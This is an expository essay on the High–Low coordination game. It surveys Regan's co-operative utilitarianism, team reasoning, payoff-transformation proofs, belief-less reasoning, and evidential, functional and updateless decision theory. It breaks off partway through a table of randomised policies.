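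Regan finds the same mistake on a larger scale in an argument about a revolution. A dictator will fall if 500 people revolt, and a smaller revolt does only harm. If 499 people have revolted, a 500th ought to join them. So if 498 have revolted, a 499th ought to join, because the 500th will follow, and so on back to the first rebel. But the argument assumes that everyone is certain to respond correctly to everyone else. It also assumes that the rebels act one after another, although many or all of them would have to act at once. If nobody revolts, and one person revolting would not bring out the other 499, each person is right to stay home.

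### Why no rule about acts will do

One might hope to replace act utilitarianism with a better rule. Regan proves that a large class of possible replacements must fail, because no theory in the class can offer both of these guarantees:

- The individual guarantee: anyone who satisfies the theory produces the best results she can, given what the others do. (Regan's name for this is PropAU.)
- The joint guarantee: if everyone satisfies the theory, together they produce the best results that any pattern of behaviour could. (He calls this PropCOP.)

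Act utilitarianism has the individual guarantee by definition, but the Whiff and Poof example shows that it lacks the joint one. A theory on which both should always push has the joint guarantee in this case but lacks the individual one, since it requires Whiff to push even when Poof doesn't, which produces 0 instead of 6. Regan's proof covers theories that are "exclusively act-oriented", meaning that whether an agent satisfies them depends only on which act he performs.

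1. Take any exclusively act-oriented theory. For each thing Poof might do, there is at least one act that the theory permits Whiff, and Whiff satisfies the theory if and only if he performs a permitted act. His motives, his beliefs and his way of deciding don't count. The same holds for Poof.
2. Assume that the theory has the individual guarantee.
3. Suppose that Poof doesn't push. Whiff can produce 6 by leaving his button alone or 0 by pushing. By step 2, pushing cannot be permitted. By step 1, something must be, so Whiff satisfies the theory simply by leaving his button alone.
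4. By the same reasoning, if Whiff doesn't push, Poof satisfies the theory by leaving his own button alone.
5. So when neither pushes, both satisfy the theory, and the result is 6 where 10 was possible. The theory lacks the joint guarantee.

Changing the 6 to a 5 turns this into a proof about High–Low, which explains why the literature on the game repeatedly ends in the same dilemma. A rule that requires a player to make the best reply to what her partner does permits Low whenever he plays Low, while a rule that requires High regardless, such as Harsanyi and Selten's axiom, gives her 5 less than Low would whenever he plays Low.

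The proof is valid, so anyone who wants both guarantees has to give up step 1. Regan shows that it is easy to do this uselessly. Consider the rule "If the other pushes, push; if he doesn't, leave your button alone while thinking of a larger number than he does." Both agents can obey it only if both push, since they cannot each think of the larger number. The rule therefore has both guarantees in this game, but nobody would take it seriously as a theory of what to do. Giving each agent an infallible method for finding the act that act utilitarianism requires would not help either. If neither was going to push, they would both correctly conclude that they should not push. A serious solution has to require something besides the act, and the extra requirement has to help the agents coordinate.

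### Co-operative utilitarianism

Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, requires each agent to be ready to take part in a joint effort to produce the best results. She must identify the others who are also ready, who understand the situation, and who have correctly identified their fellow co-operators. She must then find out how the non-co-operators are behaving or would respond, identify the best plan for the co-operators given that behaviour, and do her part in it.

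If Whiff and Poof each recognise the other as a co-operator, both push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff recognises that he is unavailable for co-operation and doesn't push either, which secures the payoff of 6. Regan describes an agent in Whiff's position as co-operating with "the empty class", and the theory then requires the same of him as act utilitarianism does.

Co-operators in Regan's sense must share a goal, understand the case, and have no false beliefs about each other's motives and understanding. Two selfish agents who both push because each wrongly thinks it will serve his own interests get the 10 only by luck, so they are not co-operating. An agent can therefore perform the right act, given what the other does, and still fail to satisfy the theory, which puts the theory outside the class covered by the proof.

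The theory is meant to have a property that Regan calls adaptability: the people who satisfy the theory, however many there are, together produce the best results they can, given how everyone else behaves. When everyone satisfies the theory, this property is the joint guarantee. Adaptability implies the individual guarantee too, for the same reason that every joint optimum is an equilibrium. If a group is doing as well as it can, no member can improve the result by changing only her own act. Adaptability also covers cases that the two guarantees leave out, such as a game in which only two of three players satisfy the theory and have to coordinate with each other, given what the third does.

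The weak point is the step at which the co-operators identify each other. Whether Poof counts as a co-operator depends partly on whether he has judged Whiff correctly, and vice versa. Regan admits that this looks circular. If each could correctly judge the other to be a non-co-operator, both would satisfy the theory by not pushing, and they would again get only 6. The coordination problem would remain, but in their judgments about who is co-operating rather than in their choices about the buttons. Regan spends two more chapters showing that the circularity is harmless, though he concedes that the finished theory still has a defect.

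Even if Regan is right, his theory describes what successful co-operators do, and Ann cannot use it to find out whether Bob is one. Without evidence about Bob, she cannot identify her partners, so she needs a version of the theory adjusted to her beliefs. Regan says that such versions exist, but to use one she would again have to decide how confident to be. He does establish that a standard for individuals can have both guarantees only if it covers more than their acts, such as how they regard and identify one another.

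### Has anyone been irrational?

A sceptic may deny that anything irrational happened, because irrationality is a fault in an agent's beliefs or choices. Ann and Bob each had a true belief and made the best reply to it. The pair has no mind and makes no choices, so it cannot choose badly. On this view, getting 5 instead of 10 is a misfortune rather than a mistake.

The sceptic is right about Ann and Bob individually, but the truth of their beliefs shows less than it seems to. Each belief is true only because the other player acted on a matching one, and if both had expected High, those beliefs would have been just as true. Beliefs about the weather are different, because the weather does not depend on what picnickers think it rational to do. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, makes a related complaint about act utilitarianism, which treats the agent as reacting to the world as she finds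 it. Much of that world consists of other moral agents, and what they think they ought to do affects what they do. A standard of choice that both players follow therefore helps to create the circumstances in which each of them applies it.

Blomberg and Petersson (2020) argue that in a moral version of High–Low, the question "what ought I do?" may have no definite answer, because what each person ought to do depends on what he can reasonably expect of the other. They conclude that an obligation on the two together cannot be just a pair of individual obligations.

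Dietz makes the fullest case that the group itself can go wrong. In his example, two industrialists each hold a stock of a chemical. If both release it, they reverse global warming. If neither does, warming continues and kills millions. If only one does, the result is far worse. Suppose both refuse, and each would have refused whatever the other did. Dietz thinks they obviously should have released the chemical, in some sense, and he looks for an explanation in terms of what each individual ought to do. He can't say that each ought to release it regardless of what the other does, because releasing it alone would be catastrophic. Saying that each ought to release it if the other does isn't enough either, because then neither does anything wrong when both refuse.

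Dietz considers three other explanations. The first is that one of the two agents should have proposed a joint release beforehand, but if both were immovable, a proposal would have achieved nothing. The second is that their refusal reveals bad character. Dietz replies that the fault seems to lie in what they did as well as in the kind of people they are. He makes the same objection to Regan, who can condemn two unco-operative agents for their attitudes but, on his theory, has to approve each one's act. The third is that their refusal was merely unfortunate, like bad weather, but the joint release was within their power. Dietz concludes that the two together had a decisive reason to release the chemical and acted against it.

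Dietz replies to the charge that a pair is not an agent by saying that it doesn't have to be one in any elaborate sense. He thinks any set of people who can act together is a group that can have reasons, and that people act together if they sincerely agree on a plan, trust each other to follow it, and then do so. This is persuasive for industrialists who could telephone each other, but less so for High–Low, whose players cannot communicate and so cannot make such an agreement. To extend his argument to them, one would have to say that a pair can reach (High, High) simply because each player can play High. A sceptic could reject that and still accept everything Dietz says about the industrialists.

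Even if the pair ought to play High, Dietz argues, it doesn't follow that each member ought to play her part, because a member who acts alone may achieve nothing or do great harm. He also rejects Christopher Woodard's weaker view that she may still have some reason to do her part even when the others will not do theirs. Suppose a million lives are at stake in a game like High–Low, where playing High together saves all of them, playing Low together saves a hundred, and a mismatch saves nobody. If your partner is set on Low, you can save a hundred people by playing Low too. But if you inherit even a thousandth of the group's reason to save a million, that reason has the weight of a thousand lives. It outweighs your reason to save the hundred, so you ought to play High even though this saves nobody.

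Dietz therefore holds that a member has a reason to do her part only if the group will act once she does. Jedenheim objects that this principle has counterintuitive implications of its own. In *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity*, Dietz later defended another exception, in which a member should stay out even though her part is crucial, because she has a special reason that the group does not share. For example, a parent might have to choose between joining a rescue of two strangers and saving her own child. This exception does not apply to Ann and Bob, who have the same payoffs and nothing else at stake.

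Under Dietz's principle, Ann inherits a reason from the pair to do her part in High–Low only if Bob is playing High. In that case she already has a reason of her own, the 10 she will get, and Dietz argues that she may not count the same benefit twice. If Bob is playing Low, she can truly say, on Dietz's account, that the two of them are doing the wrong thing together and that she ought to play Low.

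## Team reasoning: asking what we should do

Regan's proof shows that anyone who wants both guarantees has to judge a player by more than her act. Team reasoning, Bacharach's remedy for the paradox, also sets a standard for her reasoning. She has to start from the combination of choices that is best for the pair, rather than from a forecast of her partner's choice.

### The inference

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, write this reasoning out as a schema, a fixed pattern of premises and conclusion. For Ann in High–Low it runs as follows:

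1. Ann is a member of the group made up of Ann and Bob.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that each member identifies with it.
3. It is common knowledge in the group that each member wants the group's payoff, U, to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in the group that (High, High) gives a higher U than any other profile.
5. Therefore, Ann should play High.

Identifying with a group, in this sense, means thinking of it as a single agent pursuing a single objective. In High–Low, U can be the payoff that the players share, so premises 3 and 4 add almost nothing to the rules of the game, and the main added assumption is premise 2.

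Under CDT, Ann can accept that (High, High) is the best profile, but she can't conclude from this alone that she should play High, because she can choose only her own action and not the profile. She would also need the premise that Bob will play High with a probability of at least 1/3, and the payoffs don't establish that. In team reasoning, the players choose the profile itself, and Ann plays High as her part in it.

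The team-reasoning schema concludes "play High" without any condition. Reasoning individually, Ann can conclude only "play High if you expect Bob to", and the regress starts from that "if". With team reasoning, she can still forecast Bob's choice, but she does so after reaching her own conclusion. Because the premises are common knowledge, she can work out that Bob will reach the same conclusion, so her p is 1 and High is also the right choice under CDT.

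Premise 2 concerns how the players see their problem, not which action they will take, so it does not assume the forecast, though it does restrict the schema to cases where the forecast will turn out well. If Ann knows that Bob does not identify with the pair, the premise is false and the schema yields no conclusion. For such cases, Gold and Sugden describe a variant called restricted team reasoning, which follows the logic of Regan's theory. If Bob is set on Low, Ann is the only member of the team and plays Low too.

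Gold and Sugden argue that the schema is as valid as ordinary individual reasoning, which is the same schema applied to a group of one. If "this act gets me what I want most, so I should do it" is a good argument, its plural version should be good too. The two can seem to contradict each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a suspect can conclude both that confessing is best for him and that it is not best for the pair if both confess. Gold and Sugden reply that the arguments have incompatible premises, because a person can't treat himself as the agent and the pair as the agent at the same time. Both arguments can therefore be valid, but this doesn't settle which premises a player should start from.

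### From Hodgson to Sugden and Bacharach

Hodgson's rule utilitarians were already asking what they should do together, and Regan built a moral theory around the same question, as the last section described. Sugden brought the idea into economics in the 1990s, in early papers such as "Thinking as a Team" (1993). Bacharach developed a formal theory of it in 1999 and in a posthumous book (2006). The teams in Sugden's and Bacharach's work need not have a moral purpose and can be, for example, football teams trying to score.

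Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how people come to reason as members of a team. Bacharach's explanation is psychological. A player thinks about her situation through a frame, the set of concepts she brings to it, and she can reason as a team member only if "we" is one of them. He compared this to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. High–Low normally prompts people to think of "we". The Prisoner's Dilemma does so less reliably, because a player may notice that her partner could double-cross her. People do not choose their frames, although they can influence each other's. In notes from 2000, Bacharach gives the example of "Would you like to dance?", a question that can make both people think of a joint activity that neither had been considering.

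In "The Logic of Team Reasoning" (2003), Sugden presents team reasoning as a consistent way of thinking that a person can choose to endorse and that many people accept. He does not claim that rationality requires it. His account also requires assurance, so Ann does her part only if she has reason to believe that Bob identifies with the pair, accepts its objective, and endorses and acts on team reasoning. She must also have reason to believe that he has reason to believe the same of her, and so on.

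That condition looks circular because it refers to the reasoning it is a condition for. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies is committed immediately, but it doesn't have to do anything until enough others have joined. A public announcement or experience could provide the assurance. If people in a town generally give directions to strangers who ask, each of them has evidence that the others are playing their parts in a shared practice.

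Bacharach's team reasoners can act without such assurance. Gold and Colman illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If the team's payoff is the sum of the two players' payoffs, it is 5 when one player cooperates alone and only 2 when both defect. Bacharach's team reasoner therefore cooperates even if she is certain that her partner will defect and leave her with nothing. Sugden finds this troubling because he thinks of team reasoning as a way for everyone to benefit.

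In High–Low the players always get the same payoff, so neither can exploit the other in this way, but the disagreement about assurance still matters. Suppose Ann and Bob are strangers who both endorse team reasoning in Sugden's sense, and neither has any evidence about the other. Neither has a reason to play High yet, so both have to fall back on p. On Bacharach's theory, by contrast, Ann plays High if she sees the game as a problem for "us" and thinks it likely enough that Bob does too.

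### A team that settles for Low

Sugden later changed his account of what a team aims for. In his 2011 and 2015 version, the players look for an arrangement that gives each of them more than she could guarantee herself whatever the others did. Gold and Colman note that a convention can then be a solution even when a better one is available, as is the case with (Low, Low).

They are right, because both playing Low gives Ann 5, which beats the benchmark whether or not she may randomise. She can guarantee herself only 0 by choosing High or Low, since Bob might choose the other, and 10/3 by randomising with the mixed equilibrium's probabilities. With general payoffs H and L, randomising guarantees her HL/(H + L), which is always less than L, so changing the payoffs doesn't alter the result.

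Sugden's motive is practical. In a passage quoted in Duijf's *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* (2021), he writes that people who want to cooperate effectively must be ready to play their parts in practices that are less than ideal. This is sensible advice for someone who joins a population that already plays Low. But Sugden's version of team reasoning no longer implies that High is the only rational choice, which is the claim that made team reasoning interesting for High–Low. Gold and Colman set his version aside for that reason.

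### Why identify with the group?

Even in its original form, the schema shows only what follows if Ann identifies with the pair. Bacharach thought she could not choose to identify with it for a reason, because she always evaluates her options from within some frame and cannot compare the frames themselves. Sugden thinks she may choose to, but that rationality does not require it. Both hold that every goal is some agent's goal, so we cannot say what would be best until we know who is acting.

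The philosopher Susan Hurley thought a theory of rational choice should address the question of who should act. In *Natural Reasons* (1989) she proposed that people survey the units of agency possible in their circumstances, ask which of them ought to act, and work out how to contribute to it. In a later paper (2005) she argued that an individual can recognise, as an individual, that a group she belongs to could achieve outcomes she prefers to any she could achieve alone. Ann can get at most 5 by herself if Bob plays Low, but the pair can get 10, so the pair is the better agent judged by what Ann herself wants.

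Gold and Colman think this argument fails however one reads it. If Ann judges which agent is better by her own preferences, Hurley needs to explain why an individual's preferences should take priority over the group's. It isn't enough that individuals make the choices. Decision theorists sometimes model a person as a series of momentary selves with different preferences. A momentary self makes each choice, yet most people think the interests of the whole person should come first. If Ann instead judges from a neutral standpoint, such as the total good of everyone affected, she has already adopted a moral aim. Instrumental rationality can't require her to adopt that aim, because it concerns how to achieve the aims one already has.

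The first complaint matters less in High–Low than elsewhere, because Ann, Bob, the pair and an impartial utilitarian all rank the outcomes in the same order, so it makes no difference whose preferences have authority. But Ann can't make the pair into an agent by herself. If players who identify with the pair play High and the others play Low, choosing whether to identify is itself a High–Low game. Regan's problem returned in a similar way when his co-operators had to recognise each other.

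Hurley tried to stop this regress by appealing to mind-reading, the ability to tell what others are thinking. Browne criticises the attempt in *Why should we team-reason?* (2018), as Colombo and Guala (2023) note in *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs*. Mind-reading would help if Bob had already made up his mind, since Ann could find out that he identifies with the pair and join him. But if each is waiting to find out whether the other identifies with the pair, neither has yet made a decision that the other could detect.

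In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier asks which disposition a rational individual would choose to have. His "constrained maximiser" does her part in the joint strategy that rational bargainers would have agreed on, if she is assured that the others will do theirs. Sugden regards this as a form of team reasoning, although Gauthier applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma and thought that High–Low needed only ordinary individual rationality. As Sugden reads the argument, the disposition is worth having only if people can detect each other's dispositions accurately enough and enough of them already have it. The argument therefore gives people in a cooperative society a good reason to remain cooperative, but it gives two players no reason to leave Low if each expects the other to stay there. In a 2013 revision, Gauthier called this way of reasoning part of "social morality", and Gold and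 Colman report that he recognised he had no argument that it also belongs to instrumental rationality.

Gold and Colman conclude that anyone who thinks people ought to identify with a group must appeal to something beyond instrumental rationality, and that morality is the most promising option. Concern for the overall good would not be enough, since Hodgson's perfect utilitarians already have it. To help, a moral requirement would have to be about joining in with others, as Regan's is. If it were common knowledge that Ann and Bob both accepted such a requirement, they would have premise 2.

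### Changing the payoffs instead

It would be simpler to keep the individual as the agent and change what she wants, but concern for the other player only turned the Stag Hunt into a game of the High–Low type. Gold and Sugden show that the same can happen to a Prisoner's Dilemma. In their example, players get 8 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. If both players care only about their average payoff, a mismatch is worth only 5 to each, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

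Duijf proves that several familiar kinds of social motivation have the same limitation. He distinguishes material payoffs, such as money, from the values that actually motivate the players, and asks whether any plausible way of turning the first into the second would rule out Low. His first three theorems cover these cases:

- **Dislike of inequality.** Suppose that, among outcomes that pay everyone equally, a player prefers one to another exactly when it pays everyone more. Every outcome of High–Low pays the players equally, so each still prefers 5 to 0 when the other plays Low.
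- **Weighing one's own payoff against the other's.** Gold and Colman's weights added up to 1, but Duijf allows any weights. If their sum is negative, (High, High) is no longer an equilibrium. If it is zero or positive, (Low, Low) remains one.
- **Returning kindness for kindness.** When both play Low, each gives the other the most that he or she can, given the other's action. Neither has been unkind, so neither has anything to punish, and switching would only hurt them both.

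Duijf then constructs a motivation that does rule out Low. He supposes that people care about the group actions they take part in, and gives each player the value

γ × (her own payoff) + δ × (the best group payoff compatible with her action)

where γ and δ are the weights of the two concerns. The best group payoff compatible with High is 10, and the best compatible with Low is 5. In High–Low, Ann's values are therefore:

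| | Bob: High | Bob: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: High** | 10γ + 10δ | 10δ |
| **Ann: Low** | 5δ | 5γ + 5δ |

If Bob plays Low, Ann prefers High when 10δ is greater than 5γ + 5δ, that is, when δ is greater than γ. She also prefers High if Bob plays High, so (High, High) is then the only equilibrium. The closer the two payoffs are, the more she must care about participating. If they are 10 and 9 instead of 10 and 5, δ has to be more than nine times γ. Duijf proves more generally that if a game has a unique best profile, all the players belong to one team, and they care only about participation (γ = 0), then that profile is the only equilibrium.

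Duijf presents this as a counterexample to the view that changing people's payoffs cannot reproduce the recommendations of team reasoning. The writers he quotes for that view include Andrew Colman, Gold's co-author, who called team reasoning "inherently non-individualistic" in 2003.

Colman's side replies that recommendations are too easy to reproduce. For any theory that predicts a particular profile, one can give every player 1 if they all play it and 0 otherwise. A player then never does worse by playing her part, and she does better if the others play theirs. (Low, Low) is technically still an equilibrium when the predicted profile is (High, High), because a player who switches alone still gets 0. Giving each player 1 for playing her own part, whatever the others do, removes that equilibrium. The same method works just as well for a theory on which everyone should play Low, so reproducing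 a recommendation this way doesn't explain why anyone should follow it.

Colman's side also objects that game theorists normally take payoffs to include everything the players care about. If the payoffs of 10 and 5 already do, Duijf has no motive left to add, and his transformed table describes a different game. Duijf acknowledges this usage and states his results for material payoffs. He leaves open whether his construction fully eliminates collective reasoning, since it takes the group's payoffs as an input.

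Duijf's first three theorems show that ordinary concern for others does not rule out playing Low. His later ones show that we cannot tell from choices alone whether a player is reasoning as a team member or as an individual who values participation. The reply shows that the two theories differ even when they predict the same choices. They can also predict different choices. If Ann has Duijf's motivation with δ greater than γ, she plays High even when she is certain that Bob will play Low, and both get a material payoff of 0. Under restricted team reasoning, she would play Low and both would get 5.

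### Reasoning without beliefs

Colombo and Guala try to justify High without relying on a group agent or a forecast. In what they call belief-less reasoning, a player reaches the best profile without considering what the other player believes. One of their schemes uses the premise that a profile is "best for me and for you", which an individual can accept without thinking of the pair as an agent. (High, High) is best for Ann and for Bob, so Ann does her part. She never has to consider what Bob thinks she thinks, so the regress does not start. They defend this reasoning with a Principle of Relevant Information, which they consider common sense and binding on every theory of rational decision.

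Any principle about relevant information has to determine whether Ann's beliefs about Bob are relevant. If she knows nothing about him beyond the payoff table and his rationality, there is a good case for leaving those beliefs out. Any forecast that Bob will play Low would depend on a forecast of what he expects, which would depend on yet another forecast, and so on, with no evidence to support any of them. Leaving her beliefs out is more cautious than applying the principle of indifference, which would turn her ignorance into a probability of one half.

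Suppose Ann has watched Bob play Low with fifty different partners. This evidence bears directly on whether High will get her 10 or nothing. A principle that excluded it would be hard to accept as common sense, and if Ann takes it into account, she should play Low. Colombo and Guala's own view of rationality supports this. They imagine a man who takes the lift to the top of the Empire State Building, believing it to be the quickest way, and gets stuck for two hours. They say he was not irrational, because he acted correctly on the information he had. The same would be true of Ann if she played Low on good evidence about Bob.

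Belief-less reasoning is therefore strongest when the players have no evidence about each other, which is also the case that makes High–Low a puzzle. Even then, a rule about which information to use does not by itself determine what to do with it. A sceptic can agree to consider only the payoff table and still deny that "this profile is best for both of us" implies "I should do my part in it". She ignores no relevant information but rejects the inference from the profile to the act, the same step in the team-reasoning schema that is not justified under CDT.

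If rationality did require that inference, common knowledge of rationality would let Ann conclude that Bob would make it too, and her p would be 1. Belief-less reasoning would then give her everything that team reasoning does without her having to identify with a group, though it would still require a profile that is best for both players. Colombo and Guala accept that it does not apply to Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, and they suggest that some well-known defences of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma may misapply it.

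### Two profiles worth 10

Both team reasoning and belief-less reasoning have difficulty when two profiles are equally good. Suppose Ann and Bob must each choose Left or Right, and they get 10 each if they match and nothing if they don't. Premise 4 of the schema is false here, because no profile is uniquely best. If they both choose at random, they match half the time and get 5 each on average, the same as if they had both chosen Low in the original game.

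No rule that uses only the payoffs can make players match more than half the time. Swapping the names Left and Right leaves the table unchanged, so such a rule must treat them alike, and the only way to do that is to choose each with probability one half. Sugden uses this argument against theories in which rational players may consider only payoffs, since ordinary people match more often than that.

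The players can reason further if the game has a third option, Low, that differs from the two that pay 10. They still can't coordinate on a particular 10, but they can compare "choose one of the tens at random" with "choose Low", since neither policy depends on the options' names. Choosing a ten at random is worth 5 on average, because the players match half the time. Low is equally good if it pays 5 when both choose it, better if it pays 6, and worse if it pays 4. The same calculation supports Schelling's suggestion about three tens and a nine, where aiming for a ten is worth only 10/3 on average and the nine is worth 9.

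With Low at 5, the two policies are worth the same, so the players face a new tie. If Ann gambles on a ten while Bob plays Low, they get nothing. Unlike Left and Right, these policies differ in their possible payoffs, because one guarantees 5 when both players follow it and the other leads to either 10 or 0. The players could break the tie by preferring the safer policy or the one with the higher possible payoff, but these rules select different policies, so Ann and Bob would have to coordinate on which rule to use.

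Payoffs outside the two best profiles can also provide a clue. Gauthier describes a traveller going from Leicester to London in 1910, and a friend who has agreed to meet her train. When it is too late to communicate, they realise that two trains arrive at the same minute, one run by the Midland Railway into St Pancras and the other by the Great Central into Marylebone. Meeting is worth 5 to each at either station. Sugden considers a variant in which, if they miss each other, whoever is at St Pancras gets 1 and the other still gets 0. Schelling discussed a game with this structure and thought that players should use the difference as a clue, calling it "an excuse, if not a reason".

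The difference between the stations gives an individual a reason to choose St Pancras if she thinks the other person is equally likely to go to either, because her expected payoff is 3 there and 2.5 at Marylebone. For the pair, it is only a cue for choosing the same station, since any mismatch puts exactly one of them at St Pancras and so produces the same total payoff.

In Gauthier's original version, the payoffs contain no clue at all, but both friends know that the Midland carries more passengers. Gauthier argued that they can use this fact by redescribing their options as "seek the option that stands out" and "ignore what stands out and choose at random". Applied to Left and Right, the redescribed game looks like this:

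| | Bob: seek | Bob: ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: seek** | 10, 10 | 5, 5 |
| **Ann: ignore** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

If at least one of them chooses at random, they match half the time and get 5 on average. If both seek the same conspicuous option, they get 10. This table has a unique best profile, so the schema applies again and implies that both should seek the conspicuous option.

Bacharach used a similar idea to explain why two people who must mark the same object will mark the only circle among nine triangles. If both choose at random from all ten objects, they have a 1 in 10 chance of matching. If both choose a triangle at random, they have a 1 in 9 chance. They are certain to match if both mark the circle, which only requires them to notice that it is unlike the other objects.

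Team reasoning alone doesn't settle whether Ann and Bob should choose Left or Right. Left comes first in the alphabet, but most people are right-handed. Ann and Bob can conclude that they should use whichever feature they will both find obvious, but they need something they share to identify it, such as a culture, an earlier meeting or a local custom. Once they have such a precedent, even CDT is enough for them to follow it. Left and Right have equal payoffs, so the threshold is one half, and Ann should choose Left if she thinks Bob is even slightly more likely to choose it than Right.

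## Players who decide alike: evidential, functional and updateless decision theory

A shared custom gives Ann evidence about what Bob will do. If Bob thinks the way she does, her own choice is evidence about him too, and evidential decision theory (EDT) lets her use it. CDT uses a single probability p, but EDT needs two conditional ones:

expected payoff of High = 10 × P(Bob plays High, given that Ann plays High)

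expected payoff of Low = 5 × P(Bob plays Low, given that Ann plays Low)

EDT recommends High when Ann's expected payoff given that she plays High exceeds her expected payoff given that she plays Low. If her choice is no evidence about Bob's, he plays High with probability p and Low with probability 1 − p whatever she does, and EDT gives the same advice as CDT. But suppose Bob is a near-copy of Ann who makes the same choice as she does 95 per cent of the time, whether she plays High or Low. High is then worth 9.5 and Low 4.75. More generally, if Bob matches either choice with the same probability m, High is worth 10m and Low 5m, so EDT recommends High for every m above zero.

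EDT can still recommend Low if Ann's playing Low is much stronger evidence that Bob will match her than her playing High is. Suppose that playing High would leave her only 30 per cent confident that Bob plays High, while playing Low would leave her 90 per cent confident that he plays Low. High then has an expected payoff of 3 and Low 4.5. But Low's expected payoff can never exceed 5, so EDT recommends High whenever playing it would make Ann more than 50 per cent confident that Bob plays it too.

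CDT and EDT disagree when near-copies start out pessimistic. Suppose Ann thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that she will play High. Bob matches her 95 per cent of the time, so the chance that he plays High is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. Under CDT, the expected value is therefore 1.4 for High and 4.3 for Low, so CDT recommends Low. EDT still recommends High, because its expected values remain 9.5 for High and 4.75 for Low.

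### Good news and good choices

Causal theorists object that EDT confuses evidence with influence. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* illustrates the objection with toxoplasmosis, an infection that supposedly makes people fonder of cats. Suppose you would like to stroke a cat that a vet has declared healthy. Stroking it is worth $1 to you, and being free of the infection is worth $100. You think there is a 10 per cent chance that you are infected, but this would rise to 20 per cent if you found yourself stroking the cat. Stroking it can't infect you, so CDT values stroking it at $91 and leaving it alone at $90, and recommends stroking it. EDT values stroking the cat at only $81, because doing so is evidence that you are infected, and values leaving it alone at $90 or more. EDT therefore recommends giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence about something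 you cannot change, which Arbital calls "managing the news". By the same reasoning, Ann's playing High would be evidence that Bob plays High, but it wouldn't make him do so.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because CDT can support Ann's decision to play High but never your decision to leave the cat alone. Once Ann has decided on High, she expects Bob to play it with a probability of 0.95, so under CDT High is worth 9.5 and Low 0.25. CDT would support Low in the same way if she had decided on that, since both actions are ratifiable in Harper's sense. Unlike EDT, it doesn't let her choose between them by comparing 9.5 with 4.75.

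In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue that EDT and CDT both face counterexamples. They want to avoid EDT's mistakes without ignoring the link between people who decide alike. An infection can affect both your health and your liking for cats, but your deliberation does not determine whether you have it. Ann and her copy, however, share the deliberation itself. They therefore call the correlation between your action and a twin's "not spurious", and argue that you should take it into account when you ask what would happen if you acted differently.

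A causal theorist can answer that the two players deliberate separately and that changing one deliberation would not change the other. This is true of the physical events, but it doesn't settle whether Ann should imagine a change in her own deliberation alone or a different result of the reasoning that both players carry out.

### Superrationality

In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter applied a similar idea, which he called superrationality, to players who need not be copies. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) quotes its main premise: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." In a symmetric game, where the players have the same options and swapping the players changes nothing, this means they will all make the same choice. They can therefore ignore every outcome in which their choices differ and pick the best of the rest. In High–Low,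 the remaining outcomes are worth 10 and 5, so both players choose High. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both stay silent.

Hofstadter's argument works only if reasoning dictates a single answer to High–Low. If it does, that answer is High, because two players who both chose Low would have done better by both choosing High. But the sceptic denies that it does, and common knowledge of rationality leaves both actions rationalizable. If reasoning permits either action, Ann can't infer that Bob will do whatever she does.

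Copies avoid this difficulty, because they match even if reason permits both actions. They run the same procedure, including any arbitrary steps in it.

### The output of a shared procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) turns the point about copies into a general rule. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defines the theory and compares it with CDT and EDT. As the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in its announcement *New paper*, an agent who follows FDT thinks of her choice as the result of a fixed function, and that function works out which result of its own would turn out best.

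Suppose Ann and Bob both run this function on the same description of High–Low. If it outputs High, both play High and get 10. If it outputs Low, both play Low and get 5, so the function outputs High. Ann doesn't need to estimate p, because fixing the output fixes Bob's action as well as hers. Levinstein and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. Two calculators working out the same sum are linked in this way. Neither affects the other, but if the sum had a different answer, both would display it. Your infection doesn't depend on your decision about the cat in this way, so FDT recommends stroking the cat.

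FDT also handles the Left–Right game, which was difficult for team reasoners. The two options are equally good, so the function has to break the tie, perhaps by taking whichever comes first in the description. If both copies have the same description, they break the tie in the same way and get 10. A team reasoner has to guess which feature her partner will find obvious, but a copy can use any rule that does not involve chance.

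According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, FDT grew out of the updateless decision theory (UDT) that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and the "timeless decision theory" that Yudkowsky published in 2010. The paper also mentions Gauthier, whose constrained maximisers appeared earlier with the team reasoners, as one of the forerunners. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* observes that many in the online rationality community take FDT very seriously but that academic decision theorists do not.

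One reason is that they deny that a choice is rational just because people who make it do better. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point in his review *On Functional Decision Theory*, using Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One box contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the other if it expected you to take only that one. You can see what both contain. People who take only the second box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Schwarz maintains that taking both is still rational, because it gets you $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the boxes contain.

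This objection has little force in High–Low. A one-boxer forgoes $1,000, but a player who chooses High against a copy gives up nothing, because her copy has also chosen High and Low would get her 0. A critic can still reject FDT's reason for choosing High.

### One policy for two players

Copies may also randomise. Let q be the probability of High in the policy they share, and suppose first that each copy makes its own independent random draw. Both play High with probability q² and both play Low with probability (1 − q)², so the policy is worth

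10q² + 5(1 − q)² = 15q² − 10q + 5.

This curve is lowest at q = 1/3, where the payoff is 10/3, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. It rises from there to 5 at q = 0 and 10 at q = 1, so both ends are local peaks.

The dip comes entirely from mismatches. If the copies used a single coin toss, or two tosses that were certain to agree, they would never mismatch. The policy would then be worth 10q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 5q, which rises steadily as q, the probability of High, increases.

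| Probability of High, q | 0 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
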